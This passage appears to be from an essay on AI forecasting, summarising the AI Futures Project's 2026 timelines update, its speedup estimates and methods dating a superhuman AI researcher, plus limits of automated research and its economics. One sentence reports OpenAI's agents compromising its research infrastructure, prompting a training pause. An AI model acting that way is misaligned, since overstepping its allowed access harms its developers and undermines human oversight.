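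The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. The update estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's two main numbers, since 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%.

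They then asked when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They defined it as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
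| Extend the growing research gain from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's main model that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The main model gives a later date if its runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. After weighing all this, the authors all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Before this, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

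The rough agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they share much of their data. Most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff. If the true acceleration were 1.4, as METR found with models from all developers, and AI still caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, it would be about 1.2, which is what the group assumed for May. The group also wrote quickly and acknowledged that its modeling might contain errors, though it doubts that any would change the main conclusions.

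They had earlier forecast somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they revised this to about 75%. By their estimate, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Other forecasters have also come to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

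The condition about a slowdown could matter. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks this summer, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Faster research and the missing ideas

Faster research would help OpenAI's case most if it supplied what doubters say language models lack. Sutskever and Hassabis think AGI needs new ideas, and an automated researcher might find them. So far, there is little sign of models finding new ideas outside mathematics. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Such a model could greatly speed up a lab's existing program and still not find a new way for a network to keep learning. METR's estimate has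 a similar limit, because Anthropic could improve twice as fast at well-specified tasks without getting much closer to an AI that can learn a job.

Faster research could also make the models harder to pay for. If competitors' progress forced OpenAI to replace a model like GPT-5 after two months instead of four, the model would earn back about 30% of its research cost instead of 60%, unless automation also made the research cheaper. A lab could reserve its best models for its own research, but they would then occupy chips without bringing in revenue.
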